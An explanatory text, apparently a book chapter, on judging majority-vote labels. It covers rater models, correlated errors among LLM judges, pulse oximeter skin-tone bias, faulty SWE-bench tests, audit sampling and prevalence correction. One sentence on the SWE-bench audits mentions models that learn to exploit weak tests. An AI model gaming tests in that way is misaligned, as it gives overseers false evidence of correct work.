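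The main advantage of modelling difficulty is that a rater gains little credit for getting easy images right. Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 raters and 1,000 images, half of which were easy enough for everyone. On the hard half, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, the Dawid-Skene method 8.4% and majority voting 11.2%. (The paper gives the ratio of good raters to bad as 25 to 1, but a majority of mostly good raters would have made almost no mistakes, so the ratio was presumably the other way round.)

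The researchers also paid people online to judge whether 160 photographed smiles were of the kind that tightens a muscle around the eyes. Two trained experts, who also judged from the photographs, provided the answers treated as correct. GLAD's labels matched the experts' answers for 78% of the photographs, and majority labels matched them for 72%.

GLAD cannot represent an image that misleads good raters, because it gives every rater with positive ability a more than 50% chance of labelling an image correctly, however hard the image is. If 95 of 100 otherwise reliable raters choose the wrong line in a Müller-Lyer figure, the model will rate the figure as easy and count the five correct answers as mistakes.

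### When three of five raters share an error

Suppose the same five raters look at another eight X-rays. Wrists 3 and 4 have hairline fractures, which only A and B have learned to recognise. The other three raters miss them, and nobody makes any other mistakes.

| Wrists | A and B | C, D and E | Truth | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | + | + | broken | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
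| 3 and 4 | + | − | broken | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 5 to 8 | − | − | sound | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The votes on wrists 3 and 4 are the same as those on wrist 4 in the first table, but now the Dawid-Skene algorithm moves away from the right answer. It ends by giving C, D and E a sensitivity and specificity of 100%, although they missed half the fractures. It rates A and B below them, with a specificity of only 67%, because it counts the two hairline fractures they found as false alarms.

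These votes could mean either that A and B both gave false alarms on wrists 3 and 4, or that C, D and E all missed fractures there. The algorithm assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so it treats three raters making the same two mistakes as less likely than two raters doing so. By its formulas, the votes are about 5.6 times as probable under the first explanation as under the second.

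Two of its assumptions fail here. It assumes that a rater is equally sensitive to every broken wrist, but C, D and E find all the ordinary fractures and none of the hairline ones. It also assumes that, given the true answer, one rater's vote doesn't help predict another's, but whenever C misses a fracture in this example, D and E miss it too. The first failure causes the second, because all three raters find the same kind of fracture hard. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge in footnotes that neither assumption is entirely true, since some radiologists are better with certain kinds of growth and nearly all recognise an advanced cancer.

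If A and B had in fact given two false alarms, the table of votes would be identical and the algorithm would be right, so no way of counting the votes can distinguish the two cases. Raykar and colleagues' version lets a team specify beforehand that A and B are experts, but the team is then relying on knowledge about the raters that doesn't come from the votes.

The team could also measure the true answer for some examples. Whitehill and colleagues suggest fixing the labels of any examples whose true answer is known, so that the model can use them to estimate how accurate each rater is. Suppose the team gives the patient with wrist 3 a CT scan, finds the fracture, and sets that probability to 1 throughout. C, D and E are now known to have missed a fracture. In the next round, the estimate for wrist 4 rises from 0.40 to 0.75, and it then climbs towards 1. The scan corrects both labels because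 both wrists had the same kind of fracture. If A and B had mistaken a harmless line on wrist 4 for a crack, the scan of wrist 3 would still have raised the estimate for wrist 4, reinforcing their mistake.

### How many independent raters is a panel worth?

Real raters usually share some errors without sharing all of them. A common way to express this is to ask how many independent raters would be as informative as the panel:

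effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

r is the average correlation between the errors of two raters. It is 0 if a mistake by one doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong, and 1 if they are always wrong on the same examples. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If we scale every rater's errors to have variance 1, the average over n raters has variance (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent raters it is 1/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of raters.

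Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent raters nine language models from seven developers were equivalent to. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, choosing between the same three answers as the VariErr raters. The average correlation between their errors, r, was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent raters. Adding more models with similarly correlated errors would hardly help, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is about 2.6 here. A hundred such models would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent raters.

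The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli calculates that independent raters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. The Dawid-Skene method and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy. However, the reference answers were the majority labels of 100 people, so some of the models' "errors" may be readings that a sizeable minority of people shared.

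The formula for the effective number describes how much an average varies, not how accurate the vote will be. In the earlier example, where raters are right 90% of the time on easy examples and 40% on hard ones, r is 0.29. Going from five raters to 101 raises the effective number from 2.3 to 3.4, but the accuracy of the majority falls from 72% to 61%. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula describes the variation of an average directly only if every rater's errors have the same variance.

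A panel can also be worth using even if its effective number of independent raters is low. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only 2.6 independent raters, but the panel outperformed each combination on its own. The correlation was 0.53 between raters from the same model family and 0.34 between raters from different families, so adding a new family helps more than adding a new prompt.

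More accurate raters don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two replies. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent raters. Adding three Gemini models and five small open models raised that number to 3.8, but the accuracy of the majority vote fell slightly, from 93.3% to 91.5%.

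Correlation matters even to a team that never uses the majority label, because it affects how much evidence the votes provide in a comparison. When ten models each judge 100 pairs of replies, there are 1,000 votes but only 100 pairs. Hossain and colleagues drew many such sets from one collection to test whether one group of replies was better than another. The result was statistically significant in 79% of the sets when they treated each vote as a separate observation, and in 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

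The main practical limitation of r is that it is a correlation between errors, so calculating it requires knowing which answers are wrong. Kohli needed the 100 human raters for this, and Hossain and colleagues needed a set of examples with trusted answers. The correlation between raters' votes isn't a substitute, since two excellent raters will agree on nearly everything. An average correlation between errors can also mislead. In some of Hossain and colleagues' tests, a weakness in only a few of the models made the majority less reliable while the average correlation fell.

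### Repeating the vote with new raters

Even without a reference measurement, a team can check whether the result of a vote is reproducible by repeating the whole vote with different people. Labelling teams rarely do this, because the result of a vote looks final. Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker did it for nine well-known collections of test labels in *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?* (2022).

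Wong and colleagues repeated an earlier study, *Pervasive label errors in test sets destabilize machine learning benchmarks* by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021). Northcutt and colleagues had used an algorithm to pick out examples whose existing labels looked wrong. Five paid online workers then saw each example with its existing label and an alternative from a model, and said whether the first, the second, both or neither applied. Northcutt and colleagues accepted the existing label if at least three of the five chose it alone. Wong and colleagues gave the same examples to five new workers each, and compared the two sets of majority verdicts using Krippendorff's alpha.

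For three collections of text (newsgroup posts, Amazon reviews and IMDB film reviews), the two panels' verdicts agreed no more than chance would explain. The two majorities gave the same verdict on 64.8% of the 1,000 Amazon reviews, but chance alone would have produced 62.0%. That makes alpha (64.8 − 62.0)/(100 − 62.0), or 0.07, and it was about the same for the other two collections. Wong and colleagues call this "zero reliability", since none of the three values differed significantly from zero.

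Voting did little to raise agreement in these collections, because individual workers hardly agreed either. It raised agreement more for images. In CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, alpha was 0.18 between individual workers in the original study and 0.38 between the two majorities. Across the six image collections, alpha for the majorities ranged from 0.38 to 0.58, still below the 0.6 that some researchers recommend as a minimum.

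These figures cover only examples whose labels the algorithm had flagged as suspicious. Such examples are probably harder than average for people too, so the figures don't describe the nine collections as a whole. Wong and colleagues also couldn't obtain the sample images that some of the original workers had seen. Individual workers in the new study agreed less than the original workers had in all nine collections, and on ImageNet agreement fell from 0.47 to 0.22. Some of the disagreement between the two majorities may therefore come from differences in procedure.

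Using workers with long experience and good records raised agreement more than voting did. In a small pilot with 100 examples from each collection, Wong and colleagues used such workers and again compared the majorities of two panels of five. Alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.64 for the Amazon reviews and from 0.08 to 0.31 for the newsgroup posts, and four of the nine collections passed 0.6. The pilot can't show whether the experienced workers were more often right or had only learned the same habits.

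### What agreement can show

Low agreement between panels is strong evidence against labels that should record a single right answer. If two panels chosen in the same way produce labels with a correlation of 0.07, neither set can have a correlation of more than about 0.27 with the truth, because the limit is the square root of the correlation between the two sets. A team can therefore tell that its labels are poor without a measurement. For labels that record people's responses, low agreement might mean that the team has to ask more people, or stop reducing their answers to one.

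High agreement raises the limit without showing how close the labels come to it. Even a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it looks. In Kohli's study, all nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and that answer matched the human majority 90.9% of the time. It would have matched 99.99% of the time if the models had made independent errors. To put that much trust in a unanimous vote, a team would need to know that its raters don't share errors, which it can learn only by checking some of their answers against something other than another vote.

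## Testing the measurement before it overrules the raters

An instrument, a test or a recorded outcome can provide that outside check, but it can also be wrong. A team that replaces majority labels with faulty readings only exchanges one set of shared errors for another. The new errors may be harder to notice, because people tend to trust a number from a machine.

### Five conditions for a reference measurement

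Suppose the company from the drunk-driving example wants to use a breath tester instead of its raters' votes to label drivers as over or under the legal limit. It should check five things first.

- The reading captures the target. The label is about alcohol in the blood, but the tester measures alcohol in the breath. If a driver has just used mouthwash, the reading mostly reflects the mouthwash.
- The tester is calibrated, meaning that it reads 0.08% when someone gives it a sample known to correspond to 0.08%, and is just as accurate at other levels.
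- The company knows how large the tester's errors are, and they are small compared with the distance between the reading and the limit.
- The errors are about the same for every group of people whose labels the tester will set.
- The tester's mistakes are independent of the raters' mistakes.

A measurement error is more likely to put a driver on the wrong side of the limit when the reading is close to it. Suppose repeated readings vary with a standard deviation of 0.005 percentage points. A reading of 0.100% is four standard deviations above the 0.08% limit, so the driver was almost certainly over it. A reading of 0.083% is only 0.6 standard deviations above, so there is about a 27% chance that the true level was below the limit (if the errors follow a bell curve and levels on either side of the limit are equally common). The same problem affects any label with a cutoff, including the retinal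 thickness label in a later section.

An instrument can be accurate on average but work badly for a particular group. If 90% of the people in the data belong to one group, an instrument that mislabels 2% of them and 20% of everyone else has an overall error rate of only 3.8%.

The measurement's errors need to be independent of the raters' errors because a comparison can't reveal a mistake that both make. Suppose the majority is wrong on 20% of examples and the measurement on 5%. If their errors are independent, a yes/no label they agree on is right 98.7% of the time. If the measurement is wrong only on examples that the majority also gets wrong, that drops to 94.1%. The two then disagree on only 15% of examples, so the majority looks more accurate than it is. Errors can easily overlap in this way if raters see the measurement before they judge.

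### How thermometers came to overrule the hand

An obvious objection to letting an instrument overrule people is that it seems circular to trust the instrument because it agrees with them and then use it as proof that they are wrong. Somebody had to decide that the instrument worked, and at first they could compare it only with human judgement.

Thermometers raised this same problem. *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name, divides their history into stages. People began with the feeling of hot and cold. Then they built thermoscopes, which had no numbers but contained a fluid that expanded as it warmed. Thermoscopes were credible because the fluid generally rose in things that felt hot and fell in things that felt cold. Numerical thermometers came later.

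Suppose someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold water, then puts both into the same bowl of lukewarm water. The water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope gives the same reading throughout the bowl. The two sensations can't both be right about the water, and the temperatures the hands were exposed to earlier explain why they differ. Accepting the thermoscope's reading here means giving up very little of what people had learned from touch.

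Chang concludes that a new standard has to agree sufficiently with the old one but may contradict it in some cases. Sensation deserves respect as the earlier standard, but it doesn't have "unconditional authority". He calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge builds on the one before and can also correct it.

The thermometer needed correcting in the same way. To mark a scale, its makers needed events that always happened at the same temperature. Some chose melting butter or the first night frost, and around 1727 John Fowler used the hottest water that a still hand could bear. Jean-André De Luc found that boiling water, which looked more dependable, warmed by more than a degree between the first bubbles and a full boil. After he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, the water boiled at 112.2°C under normal pressure. In 1812 Joseph-Louis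 Gay-Lussac measured a boiling point of 101.2°C in a glass vessel and 100.0°C in a metal one. Henry Cavendish's solution was to put the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. François Marcet confirmed in 1842 that when water boiled at over 105°C, its steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100°C.

Agreement at two fixed points still wasn't enough to show that a thermometer was accurate between them. In the NYU notes' example, mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all read 0°C and 100°C correctly, but when the mercury thermometer read 50°C, the alcohol one read 44°C and the water one read 26°C. To find out which liquid expanded evenly, an experimenter would already have needed to know the true temperature.

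The French scientist Victor Regnault instead varied how thermometers of the same kind were made, checked whether they still agreed with each other, and favoured the kind that was most consistent. This tested only reliability. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that he could always have varied something else, so at some point he had to judge that the agreement was good enough.

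By 1870 the thermometer had enough authority that the Brazilian physician João Vicente Torres Homem warned that a doctor who judged the warmth of the skin by hand could easily be deceived. Gänger (2025) quotes him in *38°C*, a history of how doctors came to share a numerical norm for body temperature. The thermometer didn't determine the temperature at which a fever begins, which is a convention.

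The circularity therefore limits the authority of instruments but does not destroy it. People would have thrown away a thermoscope that showed ice to be warmer than fire. In the same way, a team should check that a measurement agrees with careful raters on easy examples, where their judgement is dependable, before using it to correct them on hard ones. A ruler passes this test for the Müller-Lyer figure, because most people can see that the lines are equal once someone covers the fins.

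The history of temperature measurement is also unusually encouraging, because experimenters could compare thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol, water or air, which had different causes of error. A team with only one depression questionnaire can check whether its results are consistent, but has much less to compare them with.

### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines light through it to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Drawing blood from an artery and analysing it is more accurate, but it is slower and hurts. Doctors rely on the oximeter to decide who needs oxygen, and a team could use its readings to label patients' oxygen levels as low or normal.

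Daniel Martin and colleagues compared the two methods in 903 critically ill adults in England, using five oximeters that the National Health Service had given patients to use at home. Across 11,018 pairs of readings, the oximeters read on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin, according to HealthDay's *Higher Peripheral Oxygen Saturation Measures Seen With Darker Skin Tone* (2026). HealthDay's *Fingertip Blood Oxygen Monitors Are Less Accurate For People Of Color* (2026) reports that the researchers used a colour-measuring instrument, so the comparison didn't depend on anyone's impression of skin tone.

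A difference of only 1.5 points had a large effect on who seemed to have low oxygen. When the blood sample showed 92% or less, the oximeter read above 94% for 1.2% to 26.9% of samples from patients with lighter skin and 7.6% to 62.2% of samples from patients with darker skin, depending on the device. False alarms became less common as skin tone darkened, as one would expect if the readings were too high.

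Suppose a patient's true level is 92% and the readings vary around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 16% of the readings will be above 94%. If the device also reads 1.5 points too high, about 40% will be.

All five oximeters also read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high. These errors partly cancel in an average, so a device can have a small average error and still be unreliable near the threshold. The exact rates may not apply to healthier people at home, since everyone in the study was in intensive care. But *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, also concludes that oximeters probably miss low oxygen more often in Black patients than in white patients, though it found too little evidence to say firmly how this affects their health.

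The bias can also pass into other labels. Sleep studies often use an oximeter to measure the severity of sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during sleep. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that oxygen-based scoring identified roughly 20% fewer of the breathing events visible in the airflow in Black participants than in white ones. Technicians who followed the scoring rule would all undercount these events in the same way. A model trained on their labels could learn to underestimate the condition's severity in Black patients, and test labels from the same oximeters wouldn't reveal the error.

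American regulators have proposed better testing for pulse oximeters but had not made the proposal final by April 2026. The Food and Drug Administration's nonbinding draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends how manufacturers should test and label the devices, partly because of concerns about skin pigmentation. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a pulse oximeter document under a changed title. According to MedTech Dive, the agency first warned about the devices' accuracy in 2021, and the draft also asks makers of oximeters already cleared for sale to check whether the devices perform differently across skin tones.

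A team can't assume that manufacturers have done these checks. Sleep Review describes a study of the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears an oximeter for sale. Only 25% of the summaries published since 2016 contained any of 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Some manufacturers may have run tests without mentioning them, but a team choosing an oximeter couldn't tell that from the summaries.

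### Program tests that reject correct code

When a language model writes code, developers can run it against tests instead of asking raters whether it looks right. The 2023 benchmark SWE-bench does this with real faults from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the fault and the code from before the repair, but not the tests. Its solution must pass tests that the original code failed, without breaking anything that worked before.

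The tests are meant to check whether a repair is correct, but many of them came from the programmers who had made one particular repair. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove the unfair problems by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems. It kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

Many faults survived. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which OpenAI chose because its model o3 hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and a further team rechecked any faults they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of the 138:

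- In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One set tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned. A model that repaired the fault but chose another name would fail.
- In 26 problems, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description didn't ask for. In one of them, the programmers had fixed three faults at once. The description covered one of the three, but the tests covered them all.
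- The other 7 had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, which are more likely than others to have unfair tests. If none of the other 362 problems were faulty, the share for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. Choosing problems this way was also likely to miss tests that were too easy, since a model would usually pass those.

Some correct answers were suspicious too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software, so passing the test was evidence of its memory as well as its programming skill.

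OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but found similar problems there. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so more may be broken.

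The second audit also found tests weak enough to let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers identified this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. If passing the tests means "correct", overly strict tests reduce sensitivity and overly weak tests reduce specificity. A later section covers models that learn to exploit weak tests.

In both audits, people overruled the measurement. OpenAI stood to gain somewhat from that result, since unfair tests make its own models look worse. But its published examples are convincing because a reader can compare the description with the test and see which requirement the description leaves out. Specific faults that others can check make the engineers' case stronger than a vote on whether the code looked right.

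### Objective standards that contain judgement

Even a standard that sounds like a measurement may depend on someone's opinion. Doctors can learn more from biopsy tissue than from a breast scan, but a pathologist still has to examine the tissue and decide what it shows. The earlier mammogram experiment, in which Raykar and colleagues scored labels against biopsy results, therefore compared readings of mammograms with pathologists' better-informed readings of tissue.

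Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, tested how much such readings vary. Three leading specialists diagnosed 240 biopsies separately, then discussed the ones they disagreed about until they settled on an answer. Next, 115 practising pathologists each read 60 of the biopsies, from one slide per case. They agreed with the panel 75.3% of the time, but much less often for atypia, in which cells look abnormal without being cancerous. (Ductal carcinoma in situ, or DCIS, consists of abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts.)

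| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologists agreed | Gave a more serious diagnosis | Gave a less serious diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

These figures probably overstate how often pathologists disagree in practice, because the study included unusually many difficult cases, and pathologists normally see more than one slide and can ask for a second opinion. But the three specialists also disagreed, all giving the same diagnosis in only 75% of cases before their discussions. In one case, a majority vote would have kept a mistake, because two of them had missed a tiny area of invasive cancer that the panel confirmed when it met.

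Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' do. The panel's diagnosis is a careful expert label, but not an independent measurement of the disease. This may matter little for invasive cancer, because nearly everyone agrees. For atypia, a mismatch between a model's output and the biopsy result may only mean that the model's output differs from the diagnosis of the person who read the biopsy.

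Pathologists aren't fully consistent with themselves either. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* reports, citing another study, that pathologists who reread their own cases after six months repeated their diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer, 84% for DCIS and 53% for atypia. Pathologists also disagree with each other about lung tumours. *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm* describes a test of an AI tool that estimates how much of a lung tumour carries a certain protein. Three pathologists scored 199 cases for the test, and all three chose the same category in 62% of them.

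Before treating such a result as a reference measurement, a team should find the step that relied on someone's judgement and ask how often another expert would have judged differently.

### When the majority and the measurement conflict

Suppose five nurses watch a video of a dark-skinned patient, and most say the patient's blood oxygen is low. The oximeter reads 95%, which is normal. The team can resolve the conflict in three steps.

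1. Repeat the measurement. If a second reading is 90%, the first may have been a slip. If it is 95% again, the device could be right or could be making the same error twice, so the team needs a method that fails for different reasons, such as a blood sample. One good comparison may not be enough for later readings. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of American veterans, found that a recent close match between the two methods gave less reassurance about the next normal reading for Black patients than for white patients. With code, the team should rerun the tests on a clean system, because some fail only on a particular operating system or version of Python.

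2. Check for a mismatch of target. The nurses may have judged how hard the patient was breathing, which can look alarming when blood oxygen is normal. Or the video may show the patient ten minutes before the reading. In either case both answers could be right, and the team should record them as separate labels or collect the one it needs.

3. Decide which to correct. If both really answer the same question, the team should compare how often each is wrong on examples like this one. Let r be the error rate of the majority and m the error rate of the measurement. If their errors are independent, the share of yes/no conflicts in which the measurement is right is

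r(1 − m) / (r(1 − m) + m(1 − r))

If the nurses' majority is wrong for 20% of patients and the oximeter for 5%, the oximeter is right in 83% of conflicts. If the oximeter is wrong for 30% of patients with dark skin, it is right in only 37% of conflicts about them. The same reading should therefore overrule the nurses for some patients but not for others. When deciding about a single patient, the team should also consider how common low oxygen is and whether the nurses and the oximeter each tend to miss it or to report it falsely.

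If the measurement proves more reliable than the majority vote, the team corrects the label and looks for similar examples that the raters may have misjudged. Otherwise, the team keeps the majority label and rechecks other labels based on readings from the same instrument under the same conditions. If the error rates are unknown or too close, the team can mark the label as uncertain or leave the example out. It should store the votes and readings with the final label so it can undo the correction if the instrument turns out to be faulty.

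## Checking majority labels against measurement on a sample

Even if a measurement is sound enough to overrule the raters, measuring every example is seldom practical. A team can instead measure an audit sample, a smaller set of examples chosen to estimate how often the majority label is wrong.

Suppose the company with the driving videos has 10,000 of them, and five raters have judged whether each driver was over the legal limit. The police froze a blood sample from every driver, so a laboratory can still test any of them. In fact, 20% of the drivers were over the limit. The majority has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70%, which gives these numbers:

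| | Majority label "over" | Majority label "under" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really over the limit | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Really under the limit | 2,400 | 5,600 | 8,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |

Before it tests any blood, the company knows only the bottom row. It would report that 40% of drivers were over the limit, twice the true share, and it wouldn't know that 2,800 of its labels (28%) are wrong.

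### Drawing the sample

The simplest method is to let a computer pick 400 of the 10,000 videos at random. If employees chose them, they would probably favour videos that looked interesting or doubtful.

The sample has to include videos on which all five raters agreed, because a shared error often produces a unanimous wrong answer. Suppose the raters were unanimous on 7,000 videos and wrong on 1,400 of them, and split on the other 3,000, where the majority was also wrong on 1,400. If the company tested only the 3,000 disputed videos, it would find half of the errors and might treat its labels as clean while 1,400 were still wrong.

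The same applies to automated raters. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide led by the UK AI Security Institute, discusses programs that search the records of AI systems for behaviour such as refusing a task. If a program reports only the cases it finds, the guide advises also checking a sample of those it didn't report.

A team may still want to look harder at some kinds of example. It can divide the examples into groups, called strata, draw a random sample from each, and weight the results by the size of each group. If the company tests 100 unanimous videos and 300 disputed ones, it should expect to find about 20 and 140 wrong labels. The raw error rate would be 160/400, or 40%, which is too high because the sample contains too many disputed videos. The weighted estimate is right:

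(7,000 × 20/100 + 3,000 × 140/300) / 10,000 = 28%

This division of the 400 tests is good for studying disputed videos but poor for estimating the overall error rate. The estimate's margin of error is about 5.7 percentage points, compared with 4.2 if the company tests the two groups in proportion to their numbers, with 280 unanimous videos and 120 disputed ones.

Some measurements will be missing, and the gaps may not be random. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) describes an East African survey in which 19 of 244 pregnant participants refused a rapid HIV test. Those who refused were younger and more educated on average, so the researchers gave more weight to tested participants who resembled them. The company should likewise record which videos had unusable blood samples, rather than just replacing those videos with the next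 ones on the list.

### Measuring and counting

The person measuring shouldn't know the majority label. A technician who knows that five raters thought a driver was drunk might repeat a reading of 0.079% but accept one of 0.081%. The risk is greater when the reference is a careful person's judgement instead of a machine's reading. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used people to check a model that judged whether recommended products were in a catalogue. It acknowledges that the labelling form displayed the model's verdict, which makes people more likely to agree with it.

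One careful measurement per example is usually enough if the target is objective, as Dubois and colleagues also advise. The company then counts how often each combination of majority label and blood test occurred. A typical random sample of 400 would give this table:

| | Majority label "over" | Majority label "under" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test over | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Blood test under | 96 | 224 | 320 |

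The estimated error rate is (96 + 16)/400, or 28%. Sensitivity is 64/80, or 80%, and specificity is 224/320, or 70%. Another sample would have given slightly different figures, so each estimate needs a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. For a share x among n examples, the usual approximation is

x ± 1.96 × √(x(1 − x)/n)

This gives a margin of 4.4 points for the error rate, 5.0 for specificity and 8.8 for sensitivity. Sensitivity is the least certain because only 80 of the 400 drivers were over the limit. To reduce its margin to 5 points, the company would need about 246 drivers over the limit, which would take about 1,230 blood tests.

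Dubois and colleagues call the right sample size an open question, and in their example they measured 25% of the data. But unless the sample is a large part of the dataset, precision depends on how many examples the team measures, not on the percentage. Testing 400 videos would be almost as informative about a set of a million as about a set of 10,000. The approximation for the margin of error fails when a count is very small. If a team measures 100 unanimous labels and finds no errors, the approximation gives a margin of zero, although the true error rate could be as high as 3%.

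### Verification bias

Verification bias arises when the decision to measure an example depends on the judgement that the measurement is meant to check. Doctors often have this problem because they don't perform invasive tests without a reason. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA). Men have typically been offered a biopsy only if their PSA is above a threshold, so researchers know little about how many cancers the blood test misses.

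Suppose the company tests all 4,000 drivers labelled "over" and a random 600 of the 6,000 labelled "under". It finds 1,600 drivers over the limit in the first group and 40 in the second. If it pools the results, sensitivity appears to be 1,600/1,640, or 98%, and specificity 560/2,960, or 19%. The true figures are 80% and 70%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same pattern in medicine, where checking mainly the positives makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

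The company can correct this because it knows how it chose the drivers. It tested one in ten of those labelled "under", so each tested driver in that group should count ten times. That turns 40 missed drivers into 400 and 560 correct labels into 5,600, which restores the right figures. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes a similar correction by Begg and Greenes, which uses the patients who had the reference test to estimate the results for those who didn't.

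Weighting works badly if the sample contains few missed cases. If the company tests only 60 of the drivers labelled "under", it should expect to find 4 who were over the limit, each counting 100 times. Finding 3 would give a sensitivity estimate of 84%, and finding 5 would give 76%. If the company tests none of the drivers labelled "under", it cannot correct its estimate at all.

A related mistake is to measure only the examples on which two judges, such as the raters and a model, disagree. This leaves any mistake they share unchecked. Medical statisticians call the practice discrepant resolution, and the systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that it is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* also singles it out among inappropriate practices.

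Measuring the cases where labels disagree can still help explain the disagreements. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* compared a new laboratory test for respiratory infections with another test, and used a third test to check the 86 results where they differed. The third test agreed with the new test 64% of the time. The researchers didn't change any results because of this, since they hadn't run the third test on the results where the first two agreed.

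Checking only suspicious examples can also make labels look much worse than they are. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined 50,000 ImageNet test images that other researchers had relabelled. Sixty-six image classifiers all disagreed with the original label on 1,892 of these images, and 61% of those labels were wrong, compared with 11.1% of all labels. Someone who checked only the 1,892 images would greatly overestimate the error rate and find only about a fifth of the wrong labels.

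### Correcting a total with the Rogan-Gladen formula

Once the company knows the majority's sensitivity and specificity, it can work out how many drivers were really over the limit. The majority labels a driver "over" either correctly or by mistake, so

share labelled "over" = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

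true share = (share labelled "over" + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the company, this is (0.40 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.70 − 1), or 0.10/0.50, which is 20%. The formula corrects the total without showing which labels are wrong.

The denominator is 0 if raters are as likely to label a sober driver "over" as a drunk one. When it is close to 0, small errors in the other figures change the answer a lot. The formula can also give impossible results. With a specificity of 70%, the majority should label at least 30% of drivers "over" even if all of them are sober. If it labels only 28% that way, the corrected share is −4%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue was based on three examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

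Edwards and colleagues' HIV survey shows how uncertain a corrected figure can be. Of the 225 participants who took the rapid test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. Correcting for the sensitivity of 94.1% and specificity of 96.9% found in another study lowers the estimate to 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from no infections to nearly 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* also reports that the standard interval for the corrected share has performed poorly. An alternative is the bootstrap, which redraws the data at random thousands of times, repeats the whole calculation each time and reports the range of the results.

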